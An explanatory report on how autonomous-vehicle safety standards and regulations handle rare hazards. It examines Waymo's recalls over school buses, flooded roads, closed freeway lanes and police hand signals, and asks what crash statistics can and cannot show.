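| | Car behaves safely | Car behaves dangerously |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the developer | Area 1: a pedestrian on a crosswalk by day | Area 2: a person lying on a dark road, after a failed track test |
| Unknown to the developer | Area 4: an odd scene the car would handle well | Area 3: an odd scene the car would handle badly |

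Engineers shrink area 2 by changing the system and testing it again. They can improve a sensor or an algorithm, restrict where and when the car drives, or hand control to a human driver if there is one. They test sensing, planning and braking separately, then the whole car.

To shrink area 3 (unknown hazardous scenarios), developers have to find these scenarios through long road drives, searches of fleet data or simulated traffic that makes the planner fail. Each discovery first moves a scenario into area 2 (known hazardous scenarios), so a successful search lengthens the list of known problems. It doesn't reveal how many unknown hazardous scenarios remain.

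### What a validation target can prove

The developer therefore argues about area 3 indirectly, using an acceptance criterion and a validation target. The acceptance criterion is the tolerable level of risk, for example one accident per so many kilometers, based on traffic statistics. The validation target is a result that would show the car meets the criterion, such as a set number of hours of test driving without dangerous behavior.

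Dangerous behavior doesn't always hurt anyone. In ISO's model, harm also requires a scene in which someone can get hurt and a failure to bring the situation under control. A developer can use this to turn a limit on injuries into a limit on behavior:

injury rate = rate of dangerous behavior × P(someone is exposed) × P(nobody prevents the crash) × P(the injury is severe)

Suppose the criterion allows one severe injury per 100 million miles from needless hard braking. Another car is close behind 10% of the time, its driver fails to stop in 1% of those cases, and 10% of the resulting crashes cause a severe injury. These probabilities multiply to 0.0001, so the car can brake hard needlessly up to once every 10,000 miles and still meet the criterion. By the rule of three, 30,000 miles without needless hard braking would support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the car stays within that limit.

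When a car fails to react to a person lying in its path, someone is exposed by definition, the person probably can't move away, there is no driver to step in, and the injury is likely to be severe. All three probabilities are close to 1, so the validation target rises to about 300 million miles. Validation targets therefore work well for frequent mistakes that seldom hurt anyone, but badly for the rare, usually harmful mistakes that make the long tail dangerous.

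To complete the argument, the developer shows that the known dangerous scenarios are under control, that the search for unknown ones was thorough and that the car met its validation targets. The developer then judges whether the remaining risk meets the acceptance criterion and recommends for or against release. After release, the developer has to keep watching for new problems, a duty ISO added in the 2022 edition. Throughout, the developer claims only that the remaining risk is not unreasonable, which doesn't require area 3 to be empty. ISO defines unreasonable risk by "valid societal moral concepts" rather than by a number.

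### UL 4600 and the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, from the American standards organization UL (2023), is a standard for judging whether the safety case for a vehicle that operates without human supervision is complete and well founded. The latest edition is the third, from March 2023.

Each clause of the UL standard states a requirement, followed by a list of topics called prompt elements. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, each element is mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. In the same article, Philip Koopman, who led the drafting, described them as a "Did you think of that?" list. UL explicitly includes in the standard's scope a fire where a crowd has spilled into the street, hoses lie across the road, the traffic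 lights are out and injured people are calling for robotaxis to take them to a hospital.

The car doesn't have to provide full service in such a scene, but the developer has to consider it and argue that the risk is acceptable. Developers will often do this by excluding the scene from the operational design domain, and they then have to justify the exclusion. If a developer excludes snow, for example, the safety case still has to cover unforecast snow. The developer might argue that the car can stop in its lane, and give evidence that such stops will be too rare in the city where it operates to add much risk.

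UL 4600 sets no performance criteria or acceptable level of risk, and UL treats what risk society should accept as outside the standard's scope. UL describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, and expects developers to add topics missing from the standard's lists.

#### Safety performance indicators

ANSI/UL 4600 deals with unforeseen hazards mainly by requiring continued checks of the safety case after the cars are on the road. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines an SPI as a measurement compared with a threshold to test a particular claim in the safety case. How smoothly the car takes corners may matter to passengers, but it usually isn't an SPI because no safety claim depends on it.

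Suppose a developer assumes in its safety case that the fleet will meet a person lying in the road once every 5 million miles, but the logs record one every million miles. Even if the car detects these people as reliably as the developer claimed, the risk from this hazard is five times the estimate. The developer then has to improve the car, restrict its use or justify the higher risk.

Because crashes are rare, developers also measure conditions that often precede them. The European Commission tested two such measures on American driving recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. If a random crash were compared with a random stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead would correctly identify the crash about 88% of the time, and the time to collision about 83%. Both measures are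 useful for detecting risky driving in traffic, but a car that calculates them from its own perception will log nothing unusual if it never detects a person on the ground.

### One hazard through both standards

People lying in the road are a good test of these standards because they are rare and very vulnerable. In Japan, they made up 0.6% of pedestrian casualties between 2012 and 2016 but 8.3% of pedestrian deaths. Under ISO 21448, a developer would have to produce roughly the following:

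1. **A specification** that covers people on the ground. If it mentions only pedestrians who stand, walk or run, it is incomplete.
2. **A risk evaluation** of driving on toward such a person, with an acceptance criterion.
3. **A list of weaknesses and triggers.** The detector may have seen few people lying down, and dark clothing on wet asphalt may hide them. The planner may have a rule for driving over low objects so that it doesn't brake for plastic bags.
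4. **Changes to the system**, such as a thermal camera, a rule to stop for low objects it can't identify, or a lower speed at night.
5. **Test results** from dummies on a dark track and from simulation, in many postures and at many distances.
6. **A search for variants** that are not on the list, and an estimate of the risk that remains.
7. **A plan for monitoring** the hazard after release.

Step 6 is the hardest. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but struck her too. The robotaxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, because it had not recognized that she was underneath. Pulling over is normally a sensible response to a crash. If a developer had tested only whether the car could detect a person ahead and whether it could pull over, the car might have passed both tests.

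Under UL 4600, the developer would use the same evidence to support claims. The top claim might be that the risk to people on the ground is acceptable. Supporting claims would be that the car detects them in time, that it stops when it can't reliably identify what it has detected, and that it stays still after a crash until it has located everyone. Each claim needs evidence, and the important ones need a safety performance indicator (SPI). The developer can't easily exclude this hazard from the car's operating conditions, as it might exclude snow, because no map or forecast shows where someone will fall.

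A safety case under UL 4600 can include conformance with ISO 21448. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by a principal contributor to the standard, describes UL 4600 as an umbrella for the other standards.

#### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds on training data

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the ideas of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to the parts of a car that use AI. It treats a dataset much like a physical component, which engineers have to specify, design, check and maintain. To cover the case of a person lying in the road, a developer would specify which postures, clothing and lighting the training data must include, check the data for gaps, and keep the test examples independent of the training examples. If monitoring later found a new variant of the case, the developer would revise both the dataset and the network.

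Requiring a data specification partly addresses implicit discounting, because someone then has to ask whether the data includes rare, dangerous cases. But the specification doesn't determine how many such cases to add or how much weight to give them.

### What the law requires in December 2026

A UN forum for vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving on June 24, 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is also for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Both require a safety case, an audited safety management system and monitoring after release. Both rely more on these than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

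Neither text is automatically binding yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month. But the United Nations' official notice for Regulation No. 185 (2026), dated July 30, gives countries six months to object, so the regulation can't enter into force before late January 2027. More than a fifth of the countries could still block it by objecting. The global technical regulation takes effect only through national law. Each country is expected to start that process, but NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) notes that a country can decline if it gives its reasons in writing.

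The European Union has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Authorities assess the manufacturer's safety concept and audit its safety management, and the manufacturer must report on the vehicles' safety in service. These requirements cover much of what a safety case contains.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the standard of a careful and competent human driver but leaves much of the detail, including what evidence companies must supply, to later regulations. The government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

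China was still drafting its mandatory national standards in June, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The standards will build on the global regulation and add more detailed technical requirements.

US federal rules do not require a safety case. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA investigates defects once the vehicles are on the road. Companies must report certain crashes, and in 2026 NHTSA asked for approval to collect these reports for another three years. It is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, which may include a chapter on the safety case. The public can comment on the guidance until July 31, 2027.

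The UN rules also leave questions open for learned policies. In October, Japan proposed reviewing how the rules should treat end-to-end systems, because investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause. The Netherlands proposed auditing how companies manage their data and models, partly so that authorities wouldn't have to issue a new approval for every model update.

### Criticisms and replies

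The most serious criticism is that neither standard measures how much remains unknown. A developer can document hundreds of pages of known hazards, meet every validation target and still miss an important one. The drafters largely concede this. UL describes its lists as incomplete, and both standards depend on monitoring to catch what the developer missed. Monitoring is a reasonable way to deal with hazards that first cause near misses, but some will cause injuries first. Developers could also use Good's method to publish a rough estimate of how often new kinds of hazard will turn up.

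UL 4600 also lets companies judge their own safety cases. It requires an independent assessor, but the "Frequently Asked Questions" page confirms that the assessor can work for the developer and that the developer doesn't have to publish the safety case. The assessor mainly checks that the argument is complete and traceable, while members of the development team judge the technical substance. In comments to NHTSA, Consumer Reports (2026) warned that without outside review, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". Under Regulation No. 185, a public authority does that review as part of type approval, but it will need enough expertise to challenge a company's argument. British officials have already found requirements in the regulation that come with no provision for assessing them.

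Consumer Reports also objected that nobody has defined how to measure a "competent and careful" driver. In its survey of 2,130 American adults, 79% supported a "vision test" to show that a driverless car detects people and objects as well as a human does. Such a test would be easier to enforce than a safety case, and it could include a dummy lying on a dark road. But a fixed test covers only the hazards its designers listed, and companies would train their systems to pass it, so it should supplement a safety case rather than replace it.

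Koopman defends having no fixed tests on the grounds that the technology changes too fast for them. The "Frequently Asked Questions" page similarly states that UL 4600 prescribes no particular technology and so won't lock in outdated designs. According to the page, a new edition was expected every year or two, but none has appeared since March 2023, and driving software has changed a great deal since then.

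A developer can ignore both standards where the law doesn't require them, or follow them as a paperwork exercise. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, told Mobility Engineering that "you can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it". He saw its value in forcing a company to structure its safety argument. That value depends on whether the company is willing to delay a launch when the argument is weak.

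## Why did Waymo's cars keep passing stopped school buses?

Both standards depend on companies noticing new problems on the road and fixing them. In the fall of 2025, school districts in Atlanta and Austin reported that Waymo's cars were driving past stopped school buses. An American school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign while children get on or off, and other drivers have to stop and stay stopped. Waymo identified a cause and updated every car within two months, but the incidents continued.

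### The August update

On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the right. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove along its left side, passing close to children who were getting off (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo said the car could not see the bus's flashing lights or stop sign (Korosec, *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*, 2025). NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. By then, Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

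Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) blames a software release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. It changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Waymo describes the failure roughly as follows:

1. The car stops, or starts to stop, for a school bus.
2. The new prediction method leads the software to conclude that the car is blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
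3. An older feature, designed to keep Waymo's cars out of the way of such vehicles, calls for the car to move.
4. The car drives on while the bus's lights are still flashing or its stop arm is still out.

According to Waymo, the older feature had caused no such trouble before the release. The company's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. In October, engineers investigated a rise in these events and found the cause. On October 30, a safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release, and the fix reached every car between November 5 and 17. It gives staying stopped for a school bus priority over moving out of the way.

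Waymo filed the recall on December 10. It covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. The company knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behavior, dated September 25 to November 14, and reported no collisions.

### Austin's count

The Austin Independent School District has cameras on all 519 of its buses, so it could count the violations itself. In a letter to Waymo on November 20, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the district said it had recorded 19 since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a student had just crossed in front of a Waymo car and was still in the road when the car drove past the bus.

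Five of the 19 incidents happened after Waymo said in a November 5 letter that software updates were in place. Some of the cars involved may not have had the fix yet, since Waymo did not finish installing it until November 17.

The district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and refused to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On November 24, NHTSA asked the company whether it planned a recall. Eight days later, Waymo's safety board decided to issue one.

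On December 1, two weeks after the last car received the fix, a Waymo passed another Austin bus. The bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to a statement in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*.

In early December, the district offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot for more testing. Waymo brought two cars, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transportation director, said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that district staff spent four hours doing whatever Waymo's team asked. Waymo said it used the session to collect data on different light patterns and conditions. Its cars committed two or three more violations afterward.

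By mid-January, the district's total had reached 24. It had recorded five more incidents in about eight weeks, or 0.6 a week, compared with 1.5 a week before. The fix may have helped, but the eight weeks included the winter holidays, and the numbers are small.

### The wrong answer from Michigan

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the best-documented incident, which took place in Austin on the morning of January 12, 2026. The weather was clear and the road was dry. A school bus had stopped with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended, and an empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

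The Waymo sent a remote assistance worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" These workers give the car information or advice but don't drive it. While the Waymo waited, a fourth car passed the bus. The worker, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past with the stop arms still out. A car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles, and none hit anyone.

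Koopman has argued that driverless cars should detect situations they can't handle and request help from a person. This car stopped in the right place and sent a worker the right question, but it drove on because the worker wrongly answered "No." The NTSB has not said why the worker gave that answer or how clearly the worker could see the bus.

The software could have treated the answer as evidence instead of as an instruction. Suppose it puts the chance that the signals are on at 90%, and that remote workers answer this question correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is still:

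(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 32%

Even if the software started at 50%, the chance would be 5%. Waiting delays the car by a few seconds, while driving on could kill a child, so a planner that multiplied probability by harm would probably keep waiting or ask a second person. These numbers are made up, and the NTSB's account doesn't include the software's own estimate. But the example suggests that remote help is a weak safeguard if one mistaken answer can make a stopped car move.

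### NHTSA's second investigation

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to determine whether the fix had been adequate. NHTSA said most incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA keeps the total confidential. If that total includes the 12 earlier citations from the recall report, and most of the incidents came after the fix, at least 13 must have followed it, well above the five that Austin added by mid-January.

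The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them happened after it. The faulty release was on most cars for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it. If NHTSA's count runs through the following fall, it covers perhaps 35 school weeks after the fix. The weekly rate could then have fallen by two-thirds and still produced more incidents after the fix than before it. But the recall was supposed to stop the incidents, and they continued.

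Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". That is encouraging, since Austin's cameras would probably have caught a car that kept passing stopped school buses there. But a car can pass a bus that has no camera without being cited, so the lack of citations doesn't prove that the problem is fixed. A recall query is not a finding against the company, although it can lead to a new or wider recall. The NTSB was still investigating in November.

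### Four explanations

The documents suggest four possible causes, and each one predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | When incidents should start | What the car should do | What should stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little data | As soon as the cars meet school buses | Miss the bus or misread its signals | More varied examples |
| Side effect of an update | When the update reaches the fleet | Fail at something it used to do well | Repairing or reversing the update |
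| Conflict between two rules | Whenever both rules apply | Stop, then move off too early | Ranking one rule above the other |
| Human error | At any time | Stop, ask for help and follow a wrong answer | Better answers, or less reliance on a single one |

The best explanation for the fall incidents is that the update's new predictions brought two existing rules into conflict, one for stopping and one for clearing the way. This fits both the timing and the behavior of the cars that stopped and then moved off. But the evidence comes mostly from Waymo, which has an interest in describing a single fault that it has already repaired.

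That account probably doesn't cover every incident. Atlanta's schools counted nine violations since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026), although Reuters put the number at six. If any of them happened before the August release, the release didn't cause them. In Austin, Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, which leaves out at least seven of the city's first 19 violations. Some of those seven may have come too late for Waymo's list or never led to a citation.

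A stronger objection, from Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, is that in many of the videos the car doesn't visibly stop or even slow down. In at least one, it stops only when almost past the bus. Hafezizadeh also said some cars didn't stop. Waymo's explanation applies to cars that were "stopped or stopping", so a car that never slowed down must have had some other problem.

The problem could be a lack of suitable data. The Atlanta car approached from an unusual angle, the January car needed help to tell whether the signals were on, and Waymo went to Austin to record different light patterns. But school buses are a common sight on weekday mornings, and a general shortage of examples would not explain a sudden rise in September. Any shortage was probably of particular views and types of lights. The violations soon after the December session don't show whether data was the problem, because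 Waymo may not yet have retrained its software on the new recordings.

Human error at least partly explains the January 12 incident. No public document shows how many other incidents involved remote assistance. NHTSA tried to find out in a December 3 letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The agency asked when the software or a remote worker may decide to pass a stopped bus, and requested video of any remote assistance.

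Waymo's cars most likely kept passing stopped school buses for several reasons. The fix may well have removed the conflict between the two rules but left problems with recognizing signals and with remote assistance.

### Why testing can miss a regression

A regression, in which an update breaks something that used to work, can be hard to notice if it affects only an uncommon situation. At two million miles a week, Waymo's cars drove about 18 million miles in the nine weeks before the fix was complete, and they received 12 related citations, or one per 1.5 million miles. By the rule of three, a test fleet with the same rate would have to drive about 4.5 million ordinary miles for a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. The true rate was higher, because not every incident leads to a citation, but a long test drive could still have included no incidents.

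The fault also caused no collisions, so comparing crash rates before and after the update would not have revealed it. A test built around stopped school buses could have found it much faster, but only if the test included traffic that made the software register the car as being in the way. Waymo doesn't say in the recall report whether it ran such a test before the August release.

Koopman sees the case as confirmation that miles driven on earlier software don't show that a new version is safe. Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, mostly on earlier versions, and the company says the behavior first appeared with the August release.

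Koopman also speculates that Waymo had moved to end-to-end learning, which may handle ordinary driving better but make edge cases harder to fix. However, the recall report mentions only a change to prediction.

### Waymo and human drivers

When Waymo announced the recall, it said its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). That figure covers all kinds of driving, so it is weak evidence of how the cars behave around school buses. Waymo also told an Austin television station that it was "invested in" outperforming human drivers around school buses, but Koopman notes that this is a goal and not a result.

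Human drivers often pass stopped school buses. Austin's cameras catch a little over 7,000 violations a year, down from between 10,000 and 12,000 before the district began using them to issue citations. Waymo had far fewer violations, 24, but it had only about 200 cars in the city. Koopman calculates that this is equivalent to 12% of the fleet, compared with roughly 1% of human drivers.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because a robotaxi drives much more than a private car. NHTSA's figures of two million miles a week and about 2,000 vehicles work out to 1,000 miles per car per week, a little over four times the weekly average of someone who drives 12,000 miles a year. Adjusting for distance shrinks the gap from about twelvefold to about threefold. Robotaxis may also encounter more buses per mile, since they work on city streets. The best measure would be violations per stopped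 bus encountered. In its December letter, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters.

Austin's police also found that about 98% of drivers who received a ticket in the first semester did not get another. Waymo's cars all run essentially the same software, so a ticket doesn't change how they drive until the company updates that software. A good fix corrects the entire fleet at once, which no fine can do for human drivers, but this advantage is much smaller if the first fix is incomplete.

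Koopman argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in any specific situation. The five other drivers who passed the bus on January 12 didn't meet that standard either, so their behavior doesn't excuse Waymo's.

Koopman argues that until Waymo could meet this requirement, it should have treated stopped school buses as outside its operational design domain. It could have avoided bus routes at the relevant times, kept away from scheduled stops, or treated every stopped school bus as if its signals were on. School buses follow published schedules, and Austin's district has had a bus-tracking app since 2016. Under the full pause that the district asked for, Waymo would have lost more than eight hours of service every school day. It would probably have lost much less by routing cars around the stops.

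## Do low crash rates show that rare situations are under control?

Waymo answered the school bus recall by pointing to its crash record. According to Waymo's safety page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Average human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes over the same distance in the same areas.

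A low average crash rate limits how much harm rare situations can have caused in total so far, but it doesn't show that the cars can handle any particular one. In 2026, Waymo issued four recalls over how its cars responded to flooded roads, closed freeway lanes and police hand signals.

### How Waymo makes the comparison

1. Waymo counts the crashes it has to report to NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault.
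2. For the human rate, it divides police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties by the miles people drive there. It leaves out freeways.
3. It gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile.
4. For crashes with any injury, it raises the human rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them never reach the police.

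The first three rows of the table are worked out from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Any injury, with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Any injury, with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
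| Any injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Any injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The 95% reduction is uncertain because it is based on only three serious crashes. A standard calculation gives a range of about 85% to 99% for the true reduction, which is large even at the low end.

The method comes from peer-reviewed papers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a Waymo study of its first 56.7 million miles. Waymo publishes the data, so other researchers can repeat the calculation.

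Some criticisms of the method matter little. Without the correction for unreported injuries, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people in them to hurt, but airbag deployments fell by as much as injuries. Average drivers also include people in old cars with few safety features, so a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million Waymo miles, compared Waymo with newer cars as well. It found 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

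Two other limits are more serious. Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports, and when it can't get a report, it marks the crash as unknown. If two serious-injury crashes were missed this way, the reduction would be 91% instead of 95%. The figures also combine every software version since the service began, so they only partly describe the current version.

### Deaths and other companies

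Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo's rate with that of human drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be three or four deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo counts fatal and serious-injury crashes together, so anywhere from zero to three of the three crashes in that category could have been fatal. The company accepts that it hasn't driven far enough to draw a conclusion.

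Waymo's cars probably cause fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, since they don't speed, drink or look at a phone. But that conclusion assumes that deaths fall roughly in line with serious injuries, which wouldn't be true if the software had a rare fault that usually killed someone.

Comparable figures for other companies are scarce. At the human rate on Waymo's streets, 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, human drivers would average about two over the 10 million miles Tesla's robotaxis have driven, with a 12% chance of having none, so even a perfect record would prove little. Raw crash counts don't help either, because Tesla's driver-assistance systems are in so many cars. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes Tesla's large share of reported crashes more to the size of its fleet than to a higher risk per mile.

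*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports driverless crashes to NHTSA. It compares the mix of crash types with that of human drivers and doesn't use mileage, so it can't show whether any company crashes less often. Its results are broadly consistent with Waymo's.

### The flooded road

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed before driving in.

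The car detected the flood but failed to act on it, so more pictures of floods in the training data would not obviously have prevented this. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) limits the defect to faster roads, where a car "may slow but not stop". It doesn't explain why. Perhaps the software gave too much weight to the danger of stopping on a fast road, or too little to the danger of the water.

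The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to bar its cars from more places and weather conditions in which they might meet a flooded high-speed road. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo was still developing a permanent fix when NHTSA acknowledged the recall on May 11 in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. Over the following year, its cars repeatedly drove into closed lanes.

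| 2026 | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six times, a car drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix | Limits on freeway driving until Waymo had improved how it handled closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars drove between cones into construction zones in the San Francisco Bay Area | New limits, a recall of 3,871 vehicles and a software update |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight incidents in closed lanes | An update on November 6 |
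| November 9 | Three cars entered lanes closed for construction | A California ban, a nationwide pause and a recall of 4,488 vehicles |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes for the spring incidents. The software sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone, and it sometimes prioritized avoiding another freeway hazard over staying out of the construction zone. The second cause resembles Waymo's explanation for the school bus incidents, in which one rule overrode another.

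The June update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made a car slow down if it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also made it easier for remote workers to help a car that had entered one. Its cars began returning to freeways on June 25.

The problem had returned by October. On November 6, Waymo released another update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Three days later, three of its cars entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame.

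At around the same time, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic in a rolling roadblock. It briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways on November 11, calling its driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that, according to the department, new incidents had occurred after corrective action for the ones in May. Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations before they can return, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo replied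 that nobody had been hurt and nothing hit, and it paused freeway driving elsewhere too. Its cars had been using freeways in five of 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

### Police hand signals

On November 19, Waymo filed the closed-lane recall and a second recall covering the same 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the second recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The Waymo followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals.

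The car had apparently recognized the signal, then stopped following it when an obstacle hid the officer. A person would assume the officer was still there and the instruction still applied. Uber's software had a similar fault in Tempe, where it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6, before it filed the recall.

### What narrower limits can do

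Waymo first responded to the flood and freeway problems by limiting where and when its cars drive. Shrinking the operational design domain in this way works immediately, without retraining a network or finding the exact cause, because a car that stays off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane.

The limits don't make the software better at handling the situations they avoid. They also work best for hazards with a known place or time. Freeways are on the map and heavy rain is usually in the forecast, but a burst water main can flood a fast road on a dry day. Cones and closed lanes are also common on city streets, where the cars still drive. Waymo could hardly have dealt with hand signals through such limits, because after a crash an officer may start directing traffic at any intersection.

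Keeping cars off freeways also makes it harder to show that a fix works. Waymo can test its software in simulation or on a closed track, but its cars drove for more than three months after the June update before the first incident listed in the November recall. A short test could easily have missed the problem.

### How an average can hide a repeated failure

The amount that one rare situation adds to the crash rate is:

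encounters per mile × P(the car fails) × P(a serious crash follows)

Suppose a car meets a dangerously flooded road once every 50 million miles, drives into the water 90% of the time, and has a serious crash in 10% of those cases. These numbers are made up. Over 271.3 million miles, the fleet would meet about five such roads and drive into nearly all of them. This would add about half a serious crash to Waymo's three and lower the reduction compared with human drivers from 95% to 94%.

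The failure would be almost certain in that situation but would barely affect the average. It would become more frequent as the fleet grew, even if the crash rate stayed the same. EVwire reports that Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week in the spring of 2026. At that pace, the fleet would meet such a flood about every 12 weeks, or every two or three weeks with five times as many cars.

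Waymo's crash comparison counts none of the 11 real freeway incidents from the fall, because it leaves out freeways. Even if it included freeways, a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anything would not count as a crash.

Waymo argues on its safety page that its crash rates wouldn't be so low if its cars couldn't handle many of the challenging situations people face. This is a good argument for situations that come up regularly, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. Based on the three serious crashes in the data, all rare situations combined have probably caused serious crashes at no more than about 15% of the human rate on the surface streets where Waymo has driven. This upper bound applies only to the mix of roads and weather in the data, and it doesn't show which situations the cars fail in.

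### One policy in thousands of cars

Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, but Waymo's cars run essentially the same software. If one misreads a row of cones, the next to arrive may well do the same.

Suppose that ten cars pass the same closed lane, and that each has a 1% chance of driving into it.

| | Separate mistakes | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of cars that drive in | 0.1 | 0.1 |
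| Chance that at least one drives in | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten drive in | 1 in 100 billion billion | 1% |

The average is the same in both columns, so an incident rate per mile wouldn't distinguish them. But construction workers may be able to get out of the way of one car more easily than ten. The five incidents in Phoenix on April 19, the seven cars in the Bay Area on May 18 and the three near Burlingame fit the pattern of shared mistakes, although the cars probably did not detect exactly the same things.

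Shared mistakes also make the crash statistics less certain. Waymo calculates its confidence intervals with a formula that assumes crashes are independent. If crashes cluster, the intervals should be wider, because seven cars failing on one day provide less information than seven unrelated failures.

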